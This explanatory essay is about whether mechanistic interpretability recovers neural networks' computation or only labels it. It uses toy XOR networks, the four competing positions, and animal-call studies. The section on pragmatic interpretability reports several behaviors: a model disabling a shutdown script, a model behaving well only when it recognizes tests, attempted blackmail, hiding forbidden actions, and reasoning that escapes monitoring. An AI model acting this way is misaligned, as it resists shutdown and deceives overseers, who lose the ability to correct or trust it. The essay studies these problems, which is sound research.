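# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Recover a Model's Own Computation or Translate It into Human Terms?

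## The question and the parts of a network it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks work on the inside. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Developers design the chain and the training procedure, and training sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples. No one writes the steps the trained network follows to answer a question or recognize a face. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not know those steps either.

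Researchers in the field set out to recover them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, in a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, long had a similar goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes it as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by splitting the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team has moved much of its effort to safety work with nearer-term benefits.

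The findings usually come as words, labels and diagrams. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives two typical examples, a neuron that "fires for the Golden Gate Bridge" and a circuit that "implements a comparison operator". The question is whether such a description states how the network computes its output or describes a condition of the network in human terms, much as a person might put an animal's call into words. The difference is like that between a program's recovered source code and a comment in the margin. Recovered code, if correct, will run and do what the original program does. A comment such as "checks the date" can be true and useful, but it fits many different programs and cannot be run.

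Some researchers openly describe their work as translation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool that translates a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers that humans can't readily interpret, into English. Their training method does not explicitly reward the English for being faithful to the model, but they still find the text informative. The lack of such a reward therefore does not by itself settle whether the text is faithful.

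### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a position. It then runs a stack of layers, each of which takes numbers from the layer below and passes new ones up. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one position. In GPT-2, a small, early language model, the list has 768 entries. It can be treated as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so researchers talk about "activation space" and directions in it.

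The residual stream is the running vector, one for each position, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the passage through layer k as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the residual stream after layer k. Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions, so that a pronoun late in a sentence can receive information from a name near the start. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the input token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP blocks. A researcher can therefore ask how much one block contributed,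 although the contributions depend on one another because each block computes its output from a stream that already contains the earlier outputs.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Inside an MLP the network multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds an offset, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and mixes the entries with a second matrix:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

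Each entry of σ's output is a neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also uses "neuron" for the hidden units of MLP layers. σ is often the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture determines what the individual neurons are. No such function acts separately on each entry of the residual stream. In the simplified picture above, an engineer could therefore rotate the stream's axes, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. This is one reason to look for meaning along any direction in the stream, not only along its axes.

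The word "feature" has two meanings that papers often mix. It can mean a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", or a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for that property. Researchers measure a feature in the second sense by projecting the activation onto the direction, which gives a single number. If every property had its own direction, an activation would be approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, with weights that change from input to input. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that only some properties have their own direction. Their definition also requires a feature to have a causal effect on behavior. Common usage is looser, and a paper may call something a feature without anyone having tested whether it has such an effect.

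Researchers first hoped to understand networks by studying single neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network uses overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions.

A two-dimensional example shows how that could work. Take three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, so that three features share two dimensions. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving the correct value for each feature. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both features can still be identified, but each appears at half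 strength. The scheme works well if features seldom occur together, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that barely overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for the image model that did most to make it popular.

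Two tools for finding feature directions recur throughout the debate. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. An SAE is one example of a stand-in for the original network, and Ladner and Althoff warn that features found in a stand-in should be trusted only to the extent that it matches the original.

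A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task. The parts may be neurons, feature directions or whole attention and MLP blocks, and they are connected when the output of one feeds into another. For example, a circuit for recognizing rectangles might have some parts that respond to edges, others that combine edges into right angles, and a last part that responds only when four right angles are present. A claim about a circuit therefore describes both what its parts represent and the steps by which they produce a result.

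### Two small networks with the same outputs

A true description of a network may settle little about how it works. This is easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand. Let x and y be inputs that are each 0 or 1. Network A has two hidden units, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), and outputs their sum. Network B has hidden units ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), and outputs the first minus twice the second.

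| x | y | A: ReLU(x − y) | A: ReLU(y − x) | A: output | B: ReLU(x + y) | B: ReLU(x + y − 1) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks output 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match, a function called exclusive or (XOR), but they compute it in different steps. Network A subtracts each input from the other, replaces negative results with 0, and adds the two results. Network B adds the inputs and subtracts twice the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, without ever comparing x with y. "It detects a difference" is true of both networks but doesn't describe how either one computes its output.

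The formulas for A and B are given. In a trained network, a researcher has to find the steps among the learned parameters, and there can be many candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then listed its possible circuits and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. In one such network, 85 different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that agreed with the activations, and found 535.8 on average. Most of the resulting explanations contradict one another. The result shows that hundreds of explanations can agree with a network's outputs and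 activations. A full count was possible only because the networks are tiny, and the result does not show that language models are equally ambiguous.

### Fit, use and steps

A single sentence about a network often contains three claims: that a description fits a state of the network, that the network uses the information described, and that it takes the steps described. Networks A and B show that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

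A description fits a state if an observer can tell from the activation whether the description is true. In network A, an observer can tell which input is larger, because the hidden units hold 1 and 0 when x is larger and 0 and 1 when y is. In network B, they hold 1 and 0 in both cases, so an observer can't tell which input is larger. But network B distinguishes two cases that A does not. Its hidden units hold 0 and 0 when both inputs are 0, and 2 and 1 when both are 1.

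A network uses information only if its output depends on that information. In network A, an observer can tell from the two hidden values which input is larger, but the output does not depend on this. If an experimenter swaps the two values, so that the state for "x is larger" becomes the state for "y is larger", the output stays at 1 because the last step adds them with equal weight. In network B, the second hidden unit is above zero only when both inputs are 1. If the experimenter sets that unit to 0 on the input x = 1, y = 1, the output changes from 0 to 2, so the network uses the information that both inputs are 1. An intervention is a deliberate change like these to an internal state, made to see how the output changes.

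Evidence that a network uses a unit does not establish which steps the network carries out. Someone might describe network B in terms of yes-or-no gates: one unit checks whether at least one input is 1, and the other vetoes the answer if both are. That description matches all four rows of the table, and it correctly implies that removing the veto when both inputs are 1 will turn the output on. But it implies an output of 1, and the actual output is 2, because the first unit adds the inputs instead of giving a yes or no. An experimenter who recorded only that the output changed, and not by how much, would have missed the error.

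Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, summarize much of this in the slogan "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real". They rank the evidence in three corresponding levels. Correlations from probes and activations are at the lowest level, interventions are in the middle, and reasoning about what would happen under a different mechanism is at the top.

Fit is the easiest of the three to obtain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to predict the emotional content of photographs. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so the plausibility of these explanations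 can't come from concepts the network has learned.

### Faithful and translated accounts

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from research on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an interpretation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process). An interpretation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to give rationales for a model's decisions. It learns to produce rationales that sound right to people, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful rationale, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

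A slightly different pair of terms is useful for claims about the insides of networks. A faithful account names parts and steps on which the network's output depends and correctly describes how the output depends on them. A translated account describes the network in human terms that fit its states, but it need not name the parts or steps the network uses. For example, "subtract each input from the other, drop the negatives, add the rest" is a faithful account of network A, while "it detects a difference" is a translated account of both A and B. A translated account can be true and helpful, and it may name the right parts, but its fit alone does not guarantee that it does.

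The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A faithful account can leave out detail, such as individual multiplications, and Barez and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends partly on the researcher's priorities. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and adds that any test of faithfulness must be able to refute the account, or nearly any account will pass. This is hard in practice because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats the assessment of faithfulness as an open problem.

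### Predicting behavior on new inputs

The distinction matters in practice largely because it affects prediction. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Networks A and B accept any numbers, so it is easy to give them inputs other than 0 and 1.

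| x | y | Do x and y differ? | A: output | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0 | −2 |

The translated account, in which the output is nonzero exactly when the inputs differ, is right about network A in all three rows and wrong about network B in all three. People had checked it only on the original four inputs, where it is correct for both networks, so they could not have seen that it fails on B outside that range. Someone who knows B's steps can work out each new output in a few seconds.

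Language models constantly meet inputs outside the tested range, since no one can try every possible prompt. In discussing safety testing, Barez and colleagues note that two models can behave the same on a test even though one relies on properties that hold up elsewhere and the other on a brittle shortcut. The difference may become apparent only when the second model fails in use. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The label "fish" would fit such a model's internal states very well on anglers' photographs, but it would be a poor guide to what the model does with a picture of an empty hand.

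## Four answers and what each predicts

Researchers disagree about how many of the field's findings are like the label "fish" and how many describe the steps a network takes. Supporters of recovery think networks contain definite algorithms that people can find and write down. Skeptics think current methods mostly translate a network's states into human terms. Some philosophers reject the choice because they think one network can have several correct descriptions. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have largely set the question aside to focus on work that helps with practical safety problems.

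### Recovery

The case for recovery starts from an analogy with compiled software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions, usually discarding the comments and the names of variables and functions. The program's structure survives, so a reverse engineer can find which blocks of instructions call which others, work out what each one computes, and make up new names for them. The engineer can also check the result by compiling the recovered code and comparing its behavior with the original's.

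In a passage that testingthewaters quotes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues hope that reverse engineering will offer a more systematic way to explain current safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of powerful future models. Anticipating problems is the hardest of these goals, because it takes more than a label that fits past behavior.

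Olah and colleagues had set out the working assumptions a year earlier in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of image-recognition networks. They proposed that features, understood as directions in activation space, are the basic units of neural networks, and that weights (the parameters connecting units) link features into circuits. They also proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Evidence for this last proposal could help settle the debate if researchers find the same wiring in networks trained separately on different data, because that wiring is unlikely to be an accident of one study. Finding only the same labels would be weaker evidence, because people with the same vocabulary chose them.

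No one disputes that a network carries out some algorithm. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that even without interpretation, one can call the network's vectors its representations and the full chain of arithmetic its algorithm. That description is exact but almost useless. Supporters of recovery make the stronger claim that the arithmetic also carries out a shorter procedure that a person can follow.

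They have two good reasons to expect to find a general procedure. Networks often answer correctly on inputs that were not in their training data, so their parameters must hold something more general than a table of memorized answers. Networks are also unusually easy to study. A researcher with access to a model can read every parameter, record every activation, change any number and run the same input again, while a neuroscientist can do little of this with a brain. But the procedure could be untidy, a very large collection of rules of thumb that overlap and correct one another.

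Hopes for recovery were high as recently as April 2025, when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Some researchers have since grown more hopeful. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that networks are already legible, though he also thinks he and Olah misread the car-and-dog circuit they had offered as an example of superposition.

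### Translation

One reason to expect translations is that the methods favor entries people can name. Researchers keep the number of active entries in a sparse autoencoder small, partly because they hope a short list will be easier to read. A person or a language model then looks at inputs that activate an entry and writes a label for it. This procedure doesn't compare the label with the steps the network takes, so any faithful account it produces is a by-product. We would expect such methods to produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, as Méloux and colleagues report.

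Hendrycks and Hiscott make a separate argument about the networks themselves in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a living body, with countless weak connections among huge numbers of components. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking spot over the one next to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that we are only assuming that AI systems contain specific steps humans can grasp.

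They also make an argument from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a billionth of that size. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognize pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago.

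Almost no one-terabyte file has an exact description one kilobyte long. A byte has eight bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 bytes and 2^(8,000,000,000,000) different files of one terabyte. Under any fixed way of reading the texts, each text can specify at most one file exactly. Short exact descriptions are therefore rare among all possible networks of that size. This count doesn't establish whether trained networks are among the exceptions, because training does not pick files at random and many different files compute the same function.

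An explanation can also be too long to hold in mind at once and still recover the model's computation. An operating system has millions of lines of source code, yet programmers can understand and repair it one function at a time because most functions affect one another only in limited ways. The disagreement is therefore about whether the parts of a network are separate enough for people to understand them a few at a time. If much of the network's computation depends on a vast number of weak connections, as Hendrycks and Hiscott believe, a short account that leaves them out will be wrong.

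The errors would tend to fall in unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and Hendrycks and Hiscott note that risks often arise in these situations. An explanation that holds for 99.9 percent of a billion prompts fails on a million, and if those include the dangerous ones, the high overall score is not good evidence of safety.

Their history of the field includes several explanations that failed when conditions changed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but in a 2020 study they barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023,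 DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to perform one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly, which suggests that other parts were also involved.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from the field "roughly nonexistent", which is harsher than their examples justify. The Chinchilla study, for instance, found part of an explanation. They also promote an alternative, representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. They describe using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. But this method also applies human terms, such as "honest", to patterns in activations. Their argument is therefore mainly against explanations built up from neurons and circuits, and it allows for useful descriptions at a higher level.

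### Plurality

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the idea that a network has one true decomposition, which they find in Sharkey and colleagues' phrase "carving neural networks at their joints". They point out that biological mechanisms contain other mechanisms. One scientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event in a larger process, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, and the smaller one is no more real than the larger. For the same reason, Williams and colleagues reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, since a researcher can look for mechanisms without insisting on the smallest parts.

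The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a well-known scheme of this kind, which Davies and Khakzar apply to neural networks. Marr separated the goal of a system (which outputs it should give for which inputs), the representations and algorithm it uses to reach that goal, and the physical or software medium that carries the algorithm out. Network B from the earlier example has a description at each level:

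- Goal: for inputs of 0 or 1, output 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.
- Representations and algorithm: add the inputs, then subtract twice the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.
- Implementation: two ReLU units with particular weights and offsets, running on a particular chip.

All three descriptions are correct. "Network B detects a difference" describes the network's goal well on inputs of 0 and 1, but it describes the algorithm poorly. Some disputes over whether interpretability recovers or translates a computation may come from mistaking a description of the goal for a description of the algorithm.

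Davies and Khakzar make a related division within Marr's middle level between semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of the operations it performs on those representations. They note that the comparison with compiled programs applies clearly to algorithmic interpretation but less clearly to semantic interpretation, especially when the researcher chooses the concept in advance, as with a probe.

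Williams and colleagues add a distinction from philosophy between a vehicle, the internal state that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. The two meanings of "feature" roughly match this distinction. A researcher can find the right vehicle but misidentify its content. In the image models that identify fish by fishermen's fingers, a researcher might find the exact direction the output depends on and still label it "fish".

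The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more general defense of higher-level descriptions in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described in less space than a complete listing would take. One of his main examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Certain groups of cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. An observer can predict where a glider will be without computing every cell, although the prediction fails if the glider runs into something. Dennett also allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each accepting a different set of errors, and that no further fact would make one of them the true pattern.

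This partly answers the argument from size. A short description can capture something real about a network without reproducing all of it, as long as people know roughly when the description fails. An observer can see that a glider is about to hit an obstacle, but researchers often do not know which inputs will make a description of a language model fail, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about unusual cases remains.

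Even if a network has several correct accounts, a readable account can still be wrong. Network A's steps are a false account of network B at any level. The conflicting explanations that Méloux, Portet and colleagues found for their small XOR network cannot all be true merely because researchers have different purposes. Williams and colleagues' standard for choosing among decompositions is how well each supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also treat behavior as evidence about mechanisms, and recommend studying where and how a model breaks down.

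A supporter of recovery could accept most of this. If two accounts agree about every possible input and intervention, it matters little which one a researcher uses. If they disagree about some case, an experiment on that case will count against at least one of them. The two sides still differ, mostly in what they expect researchers to find. Pluralists expect several good accounts that differ in scale and purpose, while supporters of the strong form of recovery expect one set of units to do better than the rest for nearly every purpose.

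### Usefulness first

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained their team's change of strategy. The team had aimed to reverse engineer models completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal. One such task is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

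The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress toward reverse engineering, and it lists several technical obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error in their reconstructions, which shows no sign of going away. A feature may be spread over several layers. Models now work over many turns, choose words partly at random and call outside tools, so researchers have to explain much more than a single pass through the network. Also, when a researcher removes one part of a network, later parts compensate. Suppose a part adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later part adds an extra 2 when the first is missing. The researcher measures a loss of only 1 and underestimates the removed part's normal effect.

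Another reason was the team's experience with its own measurements. For much of 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders and tracked how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active entries. Accuracy improved, but the team could not say what a smaller but nonzero error meant for understanding the model. It learned more by testing predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few readable entries to stay more accurate on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

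Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time on the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in activation space, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, to reduce the model's awareness of being tested, and misbehavior rose to roughly 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

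Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behavior is to read what it writes and change its prompt, without looking inside it. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had caused the behavior, and added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then complied every time. The team says it no longer believes methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than other methods.

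Google DeepMind's team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it by results on tasks. It does not say that reverse engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop trying. Nanda has been more pessimistic elsewhere. Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him on the podcast *80,000 Hours* reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

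Anthropic's team described its own change a year later, and Lindsey emphasizes urgency more. Developers need to investigate misbehavior that has already happened, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, and models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of that. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team wants to read activations directly to catch what the written reasoning leaves out. Lindsey also reports that it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms and easier to translate its internal activity into text.

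The two teams differ somewhat in method. According to the Google DeepMind team, Lindsey finds concrete tasks useful for checking results at the end of a project but is wary of focusing on them during the research. The teams' reasons show that complete recovery has been slow and that both teams have pressing problems they can work on without it, but not that networks lack recoverable algorithms.

### The risk of relying on a tool nobody understands

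A tool can pass every available test and still fail later, and nobody can predict when it will fail without knowing why it works. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that might respond only when a model openly admits to lying in its reasoning, with a thought such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team's remedy is to regularly try to break its own tests, use different kinds of data, and replace any task that no longer measures progress toward the real goal.

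The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the problem can affect a real audit. Suppose the direction that the researchers subtracted carried both awareness of a test and a general tendency to be careful. Subtracting it would then increase misbehavior even if awareness of the test had made no difference, and the figure of 8 percent would be misleading. The Google DeepMind team considers it a core difficulty that a change in behavior may be only a side effect of the intervention. It also reports that several other directions seemed to work equally well at stopping the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not cause it to attempt blackmail in the test scenario. To choose between these results, an auditor needs to know something about what each direction does inside the model.

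*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical reply to the new strategy, also raises a concern about incentives. Studying a model's insides takes a lot of resources, and under this strategy the results must compete with those of less demanding methods that treat the model as a closed box. The work that survives this competition may not be the work that produced the most understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories, least of all within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work.

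Defenders of putting usefulness first can answer that understanding can be one of the tasks. The Google DeepMind team counts any falsifiable prediction based on an explanation as a test of that explanation, such as predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving. An account of a network's steps would therefore do well under the team's rules if it made such predictions accurately. This answer is convincing for models that researchers can test now. It is weaker for future models, which the team expects to be qualitatively different, because past successes are a poor guide to such models unless someone knows what those successes depended on.

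### Predictions

A person can give different answers for different networks, such as recovery for one with six neurons and translation for one with a trillion parameters. The answers still predict different experimental results. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. Comparing a trained network with a random one is a simple test of this kind.

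The table gives a strong version of each answer. Supporters have stated some of the predictions, and the rest follow from their positions. Unlike the other answers, usefulness first mostly predicts which methods will help, and it is compatible with any of the others being right about how networks work.

| Evidence | Recovery | Translation | Plurality | Usefulness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Many properties that probes can read also affect the output in the way their labels imply. | Probes read many properties that the network does not use, and get good scores even on some random networks. | A property can matter for one behavior and be irrelevant to another. | Simple probes are often good enough, and their accuracy on new data matters more than what they reveal about mechanisms. |
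| Learned units, such as SAE features | Different methods and training runs converge on the same units, and reconstruction error shrinks as methods improve. | The units change with the method and the data, and their labels fail on unfamiliar inputs. | Coarse and fine sets of units each support correct predictions at their own scale. | Learned units help people discover unexpected things but often lose to simpler methods when the target is known. |
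| Interventions | Changing a named part changes the output in the direction and by the amount that the account implies, including on new inputs. | Outputs change, but often by the wrong amount, and rival accounts pass the same tests. | Interventions on single neurons and on large groups of parts can both have predictable effects. | Interventions give useful control even when the account behind them is very incomplete. |
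| Small networks that people can check in full | Methods find the algorithm that the full check confirms, and the same methods work on larger networks. | Methods return plausible accounts that the full check contradicts, or they succeed only because the network is small. | Several accounts pass the check, and they fit together as levels of one mechanism. | Success on small networks says little about which methods will help with large, current models. |
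| Text descriptions of activations | The text names parts and steps on which the output depends, and edits to the text predict changes in the output. | The text fits the activation and reads well, but it includes invented details and leaves out steps that have no ready words. | The text can be right about what an activation represents while another account gives the steps. | The text helps auditors find problems that cheaper methods miss, despite its errors. |

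## The comparison with translating animal signals

Biologists who study animal calls face a similar problem. They can record a call and note what was happening at the time, but they still have to find out how it affects the animals that hear it.

### Alarm calls and playback

The classic example is the vervet monkey. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published their experiments on its alarm calls in 1980, and Fischer called the study a breakthrough forty years later. Vervets in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Vervets on the ground tend to run up a tree after a leopard alarm, look up or run into dense bush after an eagle alarm, and look down after a snake alarm.

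The monkeys might have seen the predator for themselves, so these observations do not show that the calls cause the responses. Some researchers also thought that such calls expressed only how excited the caller was. To test these possibilities, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recorded alarms from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was present. They ran 88 trials and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. The table counts the trials with monkeys on the ground in which at least one monkey showed a response for longer after the call than before it.

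| Recorded alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

A more excited monkey might call longer or louder, so the researchers used long and short versions of each call and, in one set of trials, made the calls about equally loud. The responses still differed by type of call, so the sound alone was enough to produce them.

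The experiment leaves open what the call means. "Leopard", "predator on the ground" and "climb a tree" all predict roughly the same behavior. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler claimed only that the monkeys responded as though each call stood for a different external object or event. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) later confirmed that the three alarms are easy to tell apart, but noted that vervets also give similar-sounding calls during aggression. Male vervets' barks at predators on the ground closely resemble their barks in encounters with rival groups, according to *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*. Someone who had recorded only predator encounters would have no reason to doubt the label "leopard". The pattern that researchers found in a BERT neuron was misleading in much the same way, since it vanished when they changed the dataset.

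### Elephant names

More recently, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues combined playback with machine learning in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (2024). They collected 469 low-pitched rumbles from 101 callers to 117 receivers and identified the receiver of each call from the situation. For example, the receiver of a long-distance call might be the only adult in the family more than 50 meters away.

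They then trained a classifier to predict the receiver from the sound of the call. It was right for 27.5 percent of calls, compared with an average of 8.0 percent when they shuffled the acoustic measurements. Most elephants in the data called to only a few others, so the classifier could have recognized the caller's voice and guessed a usual companion. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared calls made by the same elephant. Two calls to the same receiver were more alike than two calls to different receivers, so the caller's voice could not be the whole explanation. But when the classifier was tested on callers whose calls to that receiver had been left out of its training data, its accuracy fell to 1.1 percent, no better than chance. It is still unclear whether different elephants use the same name for the same individual.

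In the playback test, 17 elephants each heard two calls from the same caller, one originally addressed to that elephant and one to another. They approached the loudspeaker and called back sooner after the call addressed to them, and they made about 2.4 times as many calls.

The elephants evidently detected something in the rumbles that was specific to the receiver. Pardo and colleagues could not isolate the part of the rumble that carries it, and the measurements that best predicted the receiver were not the ones that varied most between calls. They played whole recordings to the elephants, so the classifier and the elephants may have relied on different parts of the same sound.

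### Sperm whales

Sperm whales communicate with short bursts of clicks called codas. Biologists had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan into 21 types. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) analysed 8,719 recorded codas and found that four properties could describe them better. Each coda has one of 18 rhythms and one of 5 tempos, it may have an extra click at the end, and successive codas may gradually lengthen, shorten or stay the same length. If whales used all 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 combinations, each coda could carry about 9 bits of information, compared with less than 5 bits for 21 types. At least 143 combinations occur frequently.

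Whales seem to notice some of these properties. When two whales' codas overlap, their durations differ by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that do not overlap. But Sharma and colleagues did not study meaning or do playback experiments. They think researchers need to understand the structure of codas before they can make good test sounds, especially since this whale population is extremely vulnerable.

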